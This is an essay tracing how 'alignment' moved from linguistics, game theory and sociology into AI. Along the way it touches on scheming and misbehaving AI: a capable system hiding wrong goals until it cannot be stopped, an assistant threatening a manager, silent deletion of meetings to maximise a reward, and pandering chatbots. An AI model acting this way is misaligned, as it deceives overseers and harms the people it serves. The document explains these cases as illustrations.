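# The history of "alignment": coordination in linguistics and cybernetics, and how the AI term came to mean giving machines the right values

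## What alignment means in AI, and what a history of it must show

In artificial intelligence, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals, or respect the values, that some person or group intends. Researchers use the word for work as different as teaching a chatbot to follow instructions and preventing a future machine more capable than its makers from taking power over them. It became the name of a research field only after 2014. Long before that, linguists had described how speakers settle on shared words, and sociologists had described how people fit their conduct to one another. Cyberneticians, who from the 1940s studied control and communication in animals and machines, had described how a system keeps to a purpose. Some of these earlier researchers also used the word "alignment". To find out whether the AI usage grew out of their work or only resembles it, a historian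 must first settle what the AI usage covers.

### Current definitions

Definitions of alignment in use in 2025 and 2026 differ. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as how far an AI system tends to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Which people count varies from case to case. They may be the system's developers, its users, one community or the whole of society. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, starts from a common definition on which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should all match what its makers or operators intend. It then sets goals and values aside because scientists mostly do not know which coherent ones, if any, today's systems have. In practice, it says, much research settles for "ensuring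 that AI behaves as intended". The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), uses the same wording. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, were less cautious. They wanted the goals of AI systems, as well as their actions, to accord with human values, according to a call for papers that the linguist Mark Liberman reprinted in Language Log's *Alignment* (2025).

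An ordinary request shows how much these definitions leave open. A user tells the AI assistant that manages her calendar, "Clear my Friday." She could mean that it should cancel Friday's meetings and tell the other people, delete the entries for meetings that are already canceled, or accept nothing new so that Friday stays as free as it is now.

*Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course, lists four things a system might have to match: what the user really intends, what she really prefers, what would be in her best interest, and what is morally right. In the calendar example, these can all differ. Suppose the user intends to cancel every meeting. If someone reminded her that one of them is with a client she has chased for months, she would prefer to keep it. It may be in her best interest to keep a hospital appointment she dreads, and a colleague who has already boarded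 a train to see her has some moral claim to their meeting. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes finer distinctions, separating instructions from intentions, and the preferences that people's choices reveal from those they would ideally have.

The user's intention is also an unreliable target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that nobody can observe intentions directly. This makes them easy to reconstruct afterwards. Once the hospital appointment is gone, the user will sincerely say she never meant that one. Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. This is sensible for testing a model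 but harder to apply to the calendar, since the user may not have thought about the hospital until somebody mentioned it.

Alignment also raises the question of whose wishes count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition, AI acting in accordance with human intentions or values, does not specify for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, tells two stories that show what this assumption leaves out. In one, an assistant called Adam books the anniversary table its owner asked for, but does so by threatening the shift manager. The owner may be content, but other people have reason to object.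 In the other, everybody agrees on one true moral theory and builds it into household machines. The machines go out for the weekly shopping and never return, because the theory requires them to build wells for the poor instead, so they act morally but are useless to their owners.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) that researchers differ even over what they are aligning. Researchers focused on task reliability look at a system's observable behaviour, which should match what developers or users want. Those focused on social judiciousness look at the system together with its setting, and consider it misaligned if its outputs create or worsen bad trends in society. Those focused on takeover avoidance look at what a future, very capable system would optimise for. These ideals can conflict. A developer who gets a model to make fewer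 things up has improved its reliability and perhaps reduced the spread of misinformation. Someone who fears takeover may still object because the same work makes the model more competent, which they see as the source of the danger.

### Terms in use

*Value alignment* is the narrower phrase for bringing a machine's objective into agreement with human values or preferences. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes its failure as giving machines "objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own" (quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi). But writers often use "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" as synonyms, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023). *Value-loading* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the problem of getting chosen values into an artificial agent so that it pursues them.

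*Intent alignment* is a weaker requirement. As the researcher Paul Christiano defined it, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes models, uses this as its whole definition of alignment. If an assistant tries to cancel this Friday's meetings but a fault in the calendar software makes it cancel next Friday's, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned in this sense.

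A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means a preferred outcome. An agent unsure what its actions will lead to can weigh the number of each outcome *o* by its probability and choose the action *a* with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The formula works for any *U*, including a bad one. Suppose a programmer gives the calendar assistant a *U* equal to minus the number of entries left on Friday. Cancelling five meetings with an apology to everyone involved scores zero, and so does deleting five entries and telling nobody. If the programmer also subtracts a little for each message sent, silent deletion scores higher, and on Friday five people turn up for meetings that will not happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) covers such cases by defining an AI as misaligned when it acts on a reward function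 (the score that guides a learning system) that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. Yudkowsky (2016), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked in a talk at Stanford whether someone who could formally specify an arbitrarily powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry safely onto a plate.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, spares the programmer from writing down the numbers. People first rate or compare a system's outputs. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output they have not seen. They then train the original system towards outputs that the reward model scores well. The course slides Stanford's *aligning rl systems* refer for the method to a paper of 2017 by Christiano and colleagues. In the common version with paired comparisons, the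 reward model gives outputs A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and training adjusts the scores until the following formula fits the raters' choices as well as it can:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88 per cent chance. The reward model thus serves much the same purpose as a utility function, but it predicts people's approval of an output, which may differ from the value of the output's consequences. In the standard example, given by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a chatbot trained to produce what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

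### Word, problem and solution

Accounts of where alignment came from often mix up the histories of a word, a problem and a solution. They usually start with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) traces the "concept of alignment" to this sentence and treats it as a description of "the AI alignment problem", though Wiener's sentence contains neither phrase. Baum is more exact and traces only the core concern of what people now call AI alignment to Wiener. Jha and colleagues find a related worry, about thinking machines taking control, in Alan Turing in 1951, and date the earliest uses of the term to between 2014 and 2016. By these dates, the problem was described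 more than fifty years before it was named, or more than sixty if Turing's worry counts.

How old alignment looks depends on how broadly a historian defines it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* counts algorithmic bias, the design of machines that accept being switched off, and the question of how to combine the preferences of everyone a machine affects as alignment problems. It identifies the last of these with the problem that the fundamental theorems of welfare economics address. This definition gives alignment a long and distinguished history in economics, but mostly because it is so broad.

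Most of the word's history has nothing to do with AI. In the Language Log post, Liberman counted Google hits for "alignment" in research literature over five-year periods, and compared them with hits for "results" to account for the growth of the literature. "Alignment" rose from 19,000 hits in 1970–74, about a tenth of the figure for "results", to 1.22 million in 2010–14, about 1.6 times the figure for "results". By 2020–24 it had dropped to 967,000, roughly half the figure for "results", even as AI alignment grew into a large field. These counts include every sense of the word, so they can't show when the AI sense began, but they do show that the field took a word already in heavy use.

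The solution, RLHF, came last. Its present form dates from 2017, and developers began to associate it with the word "alignment" as they applied it to language models. Jha and colleagues point to the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained with RLHF. The paper treats untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs as signs that a model is "not aligned" with its users. Someone who learns the word from that paper may think alignment is a kind of training, and then read that training into Wiener, who was writing about purposes before reward models existed.

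### Descent and resemblance

A later idea *descends* from an earlier one if somebody took it from there. Two ideas *resemble* each other if they are alike, whatever the reason. Showing descent requires different evidence from showing resemblance.

Citation is the most familiar evidence that one idea descends from another, and it is strongest when it comes early and the borrower uses the cited idea. Writers also like to add a famous ancestor once a field exists, so quotations from Wiener in surveys of the 2020s don't show that the people who chose the name knew the passage. Personal contact, such as a shared teacher or a correspondence, shows that an idea could have passed between people, and testimony from a witness in a position to know can show that it did. In a comment on the Language Log post, a reader signing as Sniffnoy recalled that the AI sense came from Yudkowsky or his circle, who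 had earlier spoken of "friendly AI", but did not know whose idea the change was. This is fair evidence about who used the word, but it leaves open where they had found it.

Two problems resemble each other if they have the same parts in the same relations. LaCroix compares value alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ. In both cases, someone delegates, someone or something else acts, the objective may be wrong, and one side lacks information that the other has. The comparison holds whether or not AI researchers drew on economics. LaCroix notes that it is limited, because a human agent brings interests to the job, whereas a machine's objectives come from its programming.

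An earlier use of a word is easily mistaken for the source of a later one. The fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons applied "alignment" to the values of an agent forty years before AI researchers did. Since 1974 its players have chosen an alignment for each character, at first lawful, neutral or chaotic, and from the later 1970s good or evil as well. Liberman suspects that the game contributed to the word's wider spread, and he may be right. But to show that AI researchers took their term from the game, a historian would need a citation, a letter or a recollection from someone who was there.

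### Five questions for comparing notions of alignment

To compare structures one needs fixed points of comparison. Jha and colleagues use two questions, what has to be aligned and which properties it must satisfy. These suit AI research, where one side has to meet a standard. Yet two speakers who settle on a name for something may both have moved, and they may have had no standard until they met. Five questions leave room for that possibility:

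1. Who adjusts to whom?
2. What comes into line: words, ideas, conduct or goals?
3. Where does the standard come from?
4. Can the standard change on the way?
5. How do people notice a failure, and how do they repair it?

In value-loading, the machine adjusts to people, who stay as they are. Designers bring its goals into line with a standard that they set or take from another source, and its conduct should follow from those goals. One possible source is a fair process. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, defends the principles that such processes produce as the right target for alignment. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values but replies that the difficulty then lies in defining a fair process. Neither proposal gives the machine a role in setting the standard.

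Designers need people's values to stay fixed, at least while they are loading them into a machine. A machine may learn more about those values without changing them. But people's values do shift, and machines may help to shift them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and gives the example of widespread contact with AI making people readier to accept machines that act for themselves, so that they judge later machines by a different standard. Such shifts complicate value-loading, but they are a normal part of how two people work out what to call something.

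When alignment fails, people outside the machine have to notice and then rewrite the objective or train the machine again. That is workable for a machine that manages a calendar, but according to the argument behind takeover avoidance, a very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them until nobody could interfere. Its designers would therefore want it to have the right values before they let it act. *Alignment Games* (2026), a study of people working together with AI, describes the opposite arrangement. The meaning of words such as "appropriate" and "important" depends on the task, so the person and the system negotiate a meaning as they work and revise it when it fails.

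In value-loading, the designers must give the assistant the right goals before its user says "Clear my Friday". Those goals must lead it to the reading she wants, or lead it to ask her when it cannot tell. If it deletes the calendar entries and she replies that she meant it to cancel the meetings, an assistant with well-chosen goals will treat her reply as information about what she wants. The goal the designers gave it, to do what she wants, does not change.

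## Convention, common ground and alignment in conversation

Even an assistant with the right goals has to know what its user means by "clear", and it can't learn that from the sound of the word. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure built his account of language on this fact. His *Course in General Linguistics*, which two colleagues compiled from notes on his lectures and published in 1916, after his death, describes a word as a sign with two sides, a sound and a concept. The link between them is arbitrary. An ox is *bœuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other, and neither name suits the animal better. Individual speakers still cannot change the link on their own, because they inherit it from their community. Saussure called this shared system *langue* and what people say on particular occasions *parole*, a distinction that Soviet linguists later adapted.

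People could hardly have agreed on such a system, since they would have needed a language to do so. Bertrand Russell, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, made fun of the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. David Hume had suggested an answer in the eighteenth century. Two men rowing a boat have to pull in time to get anywhere, and they do it without promising each other anything.

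### Lewis on convention

The American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's suggestion into a theory. His book *Convention* (1969) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He started with coordination problems, such as that of two friends who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally well. If they go to the same one, each gets a payoff of 1; otherwise each gets 0. Each should therefore go where he expects the other to go.

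A convention, for Lewis, solves a problem of this kind that keeps coming up. Take an office whose staff say "clear" when they want someone to cancel a day's meetings, and whose colleagues understand them that way. Lewis would call this usage a convention if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of what people might do.
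4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, so long as at least all but one do.
5. There is a rival usage, which nobody could follow at the same time, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one did. "Clear" could have meant "accept nothing new".

These facts must also be common knowledge in the office, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

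For Lewis, a convention must have an alternative that everyone could have followed instead, which is his version of Saussure's arbitrariness. Everybody eats, but eating is not a convention because it has no such alternative. Conventions last without anyone enforcing them because people prefer general conformity. A newcomer who uses "clear" differently, for example, will mostly cause trouble for herself.

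The requirement of similar preferences matters most for a comparison with AI. Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention* that Lewis's coordination problems are situations in which people's interests largely coincide. Lewis thus assumes much of the agreement that value-loading is meant to produce. The office staff want the same thing and only need a way to ask for it, whereas the designers of a very capable machine worry that its goals may differ from theirs.

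Philosophers have attacked almost every part of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert imagined a circle of friends in which people ought to send thank-you notes after a dinner party but few still do. She would call this a convention, but Lewis's definition excludes it because hardly anyone conforms. Tyler Burge objected to how much Lewis requires people to know. Members of an isolated society might believe for religious reasons that their language is the only possible one, and yet speak it by convention. Lewis's account is arguably still the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which challenges it by arguing that a single person can have conventions, because she has to coordinate with her past and future selves. Someone who marks hospital appointments in red could have picked green, but next month she will need to remember which color she chose.

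### The signalling game

Lewis applied the same reasoning to meaning. Lepore and Stone explain it with Longfellow's version of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming, but Revere, who has to organise the defence, cannot. The sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would work equally well if both men used it.

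In the simplest version there are two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts, one of which is right in each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver picks the right act and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the sender uses signal A in state 1, and *q* the probability that he uses it in state 2. Let *x* be the probability that the receiver chooses act 1 after signal A, and *y* the probability that she chooses it after signal B. Adding up the ways to succeed gives each player an expected payoff of

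$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + (p - q)(x - y)\,\right]$$

The difference *p* − *q* measures how much the signal depends on the state, and *x* − *y* measures how much the act depends on the signal. If the sender always uses A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the receiver reads them that way, both differences are 1 and so is the payoff. If both players reverse the code, both differences are −1, so their product and the payoff are still 1. If the sender ignores the state, *p* equals *q* and the payoff is 1/2 whatever the receiver does. If only one player reverses the code, the payoff is 0, which is worse than ignoring the signals.

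These payoffs favour neither code, so something else must determine which one people use. Lepore and Stone describe how this can happen without any agreement. The first time people face the problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and sometimes their choices happen to match. That success gives them a precedent for the next time, and after enough successes each can rely on the other. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns to describe a similar process in which players learn from rewards. The receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts, and draws a ball to decide what to do. In the usual form of this model, a success adds another ball of the same kind. Early luck with one code can therefore determine which code the players end up using.

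A population may also fail to settle on a code that distinguishes every state. The philosopher Brian Skyrms claimed in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty", but he withdrew the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. With two equally likely states, evolution carries almost every starting population to one of the two codes. But if one state occurs 90 per cent of the time, receivers who ignore all signals and always prepare for that state already succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a population can get stuck there. With three equally likely states, about 5 per cent of simulated populations settled on a code that runs two of the states together and succeeds only two times in three.

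### Common ground

Revere needed to learn only one thing, and he and the sexton had agreed on the code in advance. But in ordinary conversation, people constantly refer to things that have no agreed name. They rely on *common ground*, which is what people in a conversation take one another to know and accept. In the chapter *Grounding in communication* (1991), the psychologist Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan give the example of a man who says "my dogs" to mean his feet. For this to work, he and his listener must both come to believe that he is referring to his feet. Clark calls this process *grounding*.

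Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how people work together to refer to things in conversation. They used figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram, which look vaguely like people or animals and have no standard names. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 figures on cards. One, the director, had his cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order each time.

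Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person who was ice skating "except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth trial called it "the ice skater". The number of turns directors took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs' error rate was only 2 per cent.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the savings by a process of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the two go on only when they both believe that the matcher has understood it. She can accept it by saying "okay" or letting him continue, or she can ask for more. When one director called a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher only answered "uh", he added that it was asleep and seemed to have ears and a head pointing down. Matchers asked for more in this way on 36 per cent of placements in the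 first trial and on 3 per cent in the last. The partners carried forward descriptions that both had already accepted.

Directors used fewer words as each trial went on, partly because fewer cards remained to tell apart. If that were the only reason, the number of words would have fallen as steeply on the sixth trial as on the first. But it fell by 4.6 from one position to the next on the first trial, by 1.0 on the second and by only 0.4 on the sixth, when the pairs already had descriptions that worked whatever cards were left. Earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer also support Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, since speakers in those experiments shortened their descriptions only when the listener could answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested only eight pairs of students, but the drop in words was large and statistically clear.

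### Why speakers become more alike, or less

The tangram players wanted to finish quickly and get the cards right. People also adjust their speech for social reasons, which the social psychologist Howard Giles studied in accommodation theory, starting with work on accents in 1973. Speakers *converge*, or move towards the other person's way of speaking, to win approval or to be easier to understand. They *diverge* to show that they belong to a different group. In an experiment that Richard Bourhis and Giles published in 1977, an Englishman with an upper-class accent asked people who were learning Welsh why they bothered with a dying language. Those who cared about their Welsh identity answered in a broader Welsh accent than before. They had understood him, so speaking differently doesn't necessarily mean that communication has failed.

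Convergence can also happen without anyone proposing it. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, analysed 56 conversations between players of a computer maze game who had to tell each other where they were. Players could point to a striking feature of the maze, trace a route through it, count rows and boxes, or give coordinates as if on a map. These descriptions reflect different ideas of the maze. A player who counts rows thinks of it as a stack of lines, while one who traces a route thinks of a network of paths. Partners tended to settle on the same scheme, seldom by discussing which to use. Garrod and Anderson suggested that each speaker reused the scheme they had needed to understand their partner's last description.

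Brennan and Clark found in 1996 that speakers can keep using a name agreed in this way after they no longer need it. Their speakers described pictured objects that included several shoes, so they had to say something like "the loafer" to pick one out. Later, when only one shoe remained, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "the loafer" to the same partner. They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner. Brennan and Clark called this a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between particular people about how to think of a thing. Unlike Lewis's conventions, which belong to a whole population, a pact may involve only two people and last half an hour.

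### Interactive alignment

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod made "alignment" the central term of a theory of conversation ten years before AI researchers began using it to name a field. Computational linguists were already using the word for matching the words of a text to those of its translation. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), Pickering and Garrod used it for the process by which two speakers' mental representations of language come to match at many levels, which they held to be largely automatic.

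Alignment begins with priming. Hearing a word or a grammatical construction makes it more available for a while, so the hearer is more likely to use it when her turn comes. Holly Branigan, Pickering and Alexandra Cleland had shown this for grammar in 2000. Two people took turns describing pictures to each other, one of them secretly reading from a script. If the script said *giving a book to the sailor* rather than *giving the sailor a book*, the other person was more likely to use that construction for her own picture, and vice versa. The effect was stronger when both descriptions used the same verb.

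This difference is evidence for the theory's next claim, that alignment spreads between levels. Two people who use the same words are more likely to use the same grammar, and sharing both makes them more likely to think of the situation in the same way. Pickering and Garrod call a speaker's mental representation of what is under discussion a *situation model*. It includes places, times, causes, intentions and the main characters. When two maze players both say "third row, fifth box", they have probably also come to picture the maze in rows. For Pickering and Garrod, a conversation succeeds when the speakers' situation models match, and shared words and grammar help to bring this about. Speakers who find a useful phrase may also keep it as a routine, with a fixed meaning for the rest of the conversation.

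The speakers' models can still differ. A hearer who cannot fit what she has just heard into her own model will query it or repeat it in a questioning tone, and her partner will rephrase. Speakers can usually make such repairs without reasoning about what the other person knows. They have to work out where their knowledge differs only if the repairs fail. In Clark's account, by contrast, speakers keep track of their common ground throughout the conversation. Pickering and Garrod think people mostly do not need to, because their own representations are a good enough guide to their partner's.

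The obvious objection is that priming can lead people to use the same words without meaning the same thing. It can explain why two colleagues both keep saying "Friday", but one may mean this Friday and the other next Friday. Several commentaries on the article raised objections along these lines. Schiller and de Ruiter (2004) criticised the idea that priming causes alignment. Metzing and a co-author (2004) objected that the theory ignores how flexibly people adapt to the particular person they are talking to. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) doubted that the process is automatic, since even recognising speech sounds takes mental resources.

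In *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod stood by their claim that speakers align their mental models through priming at many levels, with only a minimal role for reasoning about the other person's mind. They could also point to repair, which catches some of the cases where speakers' words match but their models don't. But repair starts only when somebody notices a problem, and the colleagues who mean different Fridays may not notice one until the day comes. The loafer experiment is also hard for their account to explain, because the word should be equally fresh in a speaker's mind whoever is listening, yet speakers were more willing to drop it for a new partner. Priming probably explains much of why people sound alike, but it explains less well how they know that they have understood each other.

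The theory nevertheless gave other researchers a name for what they were studying. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) report that cognitive scientists now use "alignment" for effects they once studied separately as mimicry, entrainment or accommodation, and they trace this use to Pickering and Garrod. They compare this alignment with value alignment in AI and argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values, much as LaCroix argues from language to values. But the comparison came about ten years after the AI field began to take its name, so it is weak evidence that the AI term descends from the linguistic one.

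### When one of the speakers is a machine

People adapted their words to computers long before chatbots became fluent. Brennan reported in 1996 that users took up the terms a computer used. In 2011 Branigan and colleagues published experiments in which people named and matched pictures with a partner they believed was either another person or a computer. In both cases the partner was a program that gave the same scripted answers, sometimes with an unusual but acceptable name for an object. People were more likely to copy the unusual name when they thought their partner was a computer, and more likely still when they thought the computer was unsophisticated. Priming alone would not produce this difference, because the partner's words were the same. People seem to have chosen words they thought their partner would understand.

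Using the same words as a machine does not guarantee that it has understood. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* attributes many errors between users and computers to a lack of evidence about what the other has understood. If a calendar assistant answers "Clear my Friday" with "Done", the user cannot tell whether it has cancelled her meetings or only deleted the calendar entries. If it asked "Shall I cancel your five meetings and write to everyone?", she could accept or correct its interpretation.

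Language models can also adapt to the people they talk to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took existing conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and language-learning exercises, and had sixteen models write one speaker's later turns. They then compared each model's reply with the original. The models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the original replies did in 62.5 per cent of the 48 combinations of model and source, and reused more of its words in 79.2 per cent. Models trained only to continue text generally converged more than versions further trained to follow instructions, although the instruction-trained versions repeated more names.

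In that last result, the kind of training that developers often describe as part of aligning a model mostly made models less aligned in the linguistic sense.

In that experiment, nobody talked to a model. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used real conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages, and measured each side separately. For a feature *t*, such as a particular noun, the degree to which B converges on A is

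$$P(\text{B's reply contains } t \mid \text{A's message contained } t) - P(\text{B's reply contains } t)$$

If 5 per cent of a user's messages contain "contract", but 19 per cent do when ChatGPT has just used the word, her score is the difference, .14. A score of 0 means that ChatGPT's use of the word makes her no more or less likely to use it.

On common nouns in the English conversations, ChatGPT scored .442 and its users .141. In two collections of conversations between people, speakers scored between about .10 and .13. Users therefore adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, while ChatGPT adapted about three times as much as its users did. The gap was smaller for function words such as pronouns and prepositions, on which ChatGPT scored .068 and users .035. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages.

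Some of the gap on nouns may come from the tasks people give chatbots, since an answer to someone who wants help with a contract will mention contracts. Blevins tried to allow for this by choosing nouns with synonyms where possible, and people who answered technical questions on a help channel scored only .103, so the task is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A greater limitation is that all the conversations were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old by 2026. Blevins also did not separate the effects of the models' initial training from those of later training on human feedback.

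The scores also showed no consistent rise over a conversation. Of 32 tests for a trend, 10 were significant, some upward and others downward. Blevins notes that a steady tendency to follow the other speaker can still make two speakers more alike over time. He reports that Chen and colleagues found users of a later model, GPT-4o, gradually using personal pronouns more as the model did. Neither result shows whether users and models come to mean the same thing. To test this, researchers would need something like the tangram task, in which a misplaced card reveals a misunderstanding.

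### Agreement without a fixed target

For these theories, the answers to the five questions are nearly the reverse of those for value-loading. Both speakers adjust, though not always equally. Clark's matcher can reject a description or suggest a better one, while ChatGPT does most of the adjusting. The speakers' words, accents and grammar come into line, and sometimes their picture of the situation does too. Their goals are usually not at issue, because the theorists mostly study people who already want to understand each other.

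In conversation, the standard for what counts as the right name comes from use. Speakers inherit most of their language, as Saussure insisted, but "ice skater" was the right name for a tangram figure because one player had offered it and the other had accepted it. They could shorten it on the next trial without making their earlier description wrong. Misunderstandings show up during the conversation, in a puzzled "uh" or a card in the wrong place, and the speakers repair them on the spot.

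Two speakers can use a standard they create together to check whether they have understood each other, but not whether they are doing the right thing. Two burglars working together need common ground as much as two surgeons do. Suppose the user and her calendar assistant have settled, after several Fridays, on "clear" to mean deleting the entries without telling anyone. They meet all of Lewis's conditions and never need to repair a misunderstanding, but people still turn up every week for the deleted meetings because nobody told them.

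## Aligning conduct with social norms in sociology

The people who keep turning up for the deleted meetings expect anyone who cancels a meeting to tell them, and to apologize if they don't. Lewis's five conditions do not cover these expectations. They are *social norms*, which a group enforces whether or not most of its members comply. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt described apologies and excuses as ways of keeping conduct aligned with what a culture expects. They belonged to a school that already used "aligning" for the way people fit their actions together.

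### Joint action

Symbolic interactionism is a school of sociology that studies how people act on the meanings they find in things and in one another's behaviour. Its best-known advocate, Herbert Blumer, took his main ideas from the philosopher George Herbert Mead. In a chapter of *Human Behavior and Social Processes* (Rose, 1962), Blumer wrote that each individual "aligns his action to the action of others" by finding out what they are doing or mean to do, which Mead had called taking the role of the other.

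Blumer (1966), in *Sociological Implications of the Thought of George Herbert Mead*, used the term *joint action* for what people produce by fitting their actions together, such as a family dinner, a court trial or a war. The participants usually do different things, as when a buyer hands over money and a seller hands over goods. To fit their actions together, people first have to recognise what kind of event they are in. They then have to keep interpreting what the others do and showing them what to do next, since a speaker who knows she is in a debate still doesn't know what her opponent will say.

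In another of Blumer's examples, a cashier recognises a holdup and empties the till. She has aligned her act with the robber's, although she would like to see him in prison. Blumer used "alignment" to argue that people can act together without agreeing on values, whereas many sociologists of the time thought that shared values held a society together. He wrote that people may fit their acts together as a compromise, under duress, because they can use one another, or because it is sensible. His use of the term is almost the reverse of what an AI researcher means by value alignment.

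Blumer's account does less to explain why the cashier does most of the adjusting. Rose, who edited the 1962 book and belonged to the same school, admitted that its members seldom gave enough weight to power relationships.

### Taking part and taking sides

Erving Goffman, who studied how people behave face to face, used "alignment" for the position a person takes towards others. A reader's comment on Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* lists three headings from chapter three of Goffman's *Stigma* (1963): "Group Alignment and Ego Identity", "In-Group Alignments" and "Out-Group Alignments". The book is about people whom others look down on because of, for example, a disability or a criminal record. Such people get conflicting advice about whether to identify with others in their position or with everybody else, so "alignment" here is close to taking sides.

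Goffman (1979), in *Footing*, applied the word "alignment" to much smaller changes of position. Speakers constantly shift their alignment to their hearers, often subtly, and he called such a shift a change of *footing*. His opening example was President Nixon, who had just signed a bill in front of reporters and began to tease one of them, Helen Thomas, for wearing trousers. The teasing shifted her role from journalist at an official ceremony to woman whose clothes the President was judging.

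To describe these shifts, Goffman split the speaker into three roles, according to the EMCA Wiki, a reference site for conversation researchers. The *animator* speaks the words, the *author* chose them, and the *principal* is the one whose views they express. If the calendar assistant writes an apology and sends it in its user's name, the assistant is the animator and author, and the user is the principal. Goffman's principal, unlike the principal in economics, need not have delegated anything.

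Goffman's footing covered so much that later researchers divided it up. According to Sidnell's *Reframing Footing*, it included what they now call stance, alignment and affiliation, among other things. In conversation analysis, which studies detailed recordings of talk, a listener *aligns* by going along with the activity a speaker has begun and *affiliates* by siding with the speaker's view. Tanya Stivers drew this distinction for storytelling in 2008.

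Suppose the colleague who took a train to a deleted meeting tells two friends about it. The first says "mm-hm" now and then until he finishes, then remarks that the woman did have a hospital appointment. She has aligned with his storytelling without taking his side. The second friend breaks in halfway with "She's impossible, she did the same to me", and starts a story of her own. She takes his side but doesn't align with his storytelling, because she keeps him from finishing. Neither friend needs to have come to share his words or his picture of events, as speakers do in Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment.

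### Repairing a breach

Stokes and Hewitt's "Aligning actions" (1976), which Language Log quotes at length, brought together several kinds of talk that sociologists had studied separately. People use them when something has gone wrong or is about to. For example, they may apologise or give an *account* of what they did. Scott and Lyman had divided accounts into two types in 1968, and Poulson and colleagues (2017) quote their definitions. In an *excuse*, a speaker plays down her responsibility, perhaps by saying she was drunk. In a *justification*, she accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, perhaps by saying it hurt nobody. A *disclaimer* comes before the act, as in "I'm not an expert, but...", an example from JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos.

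Stokes and Hewitt called all of these *aligning actions*, and they used "alignment" in two senses. The first, from Blumer, is people fitting their acts to one another. The second, which mattered more to Stokes and Hewitt, is people acting as their culture leads others to expect. The title of Liberman's post suggests the names *interpersonal* and *socio-cultural* alignment for the two.

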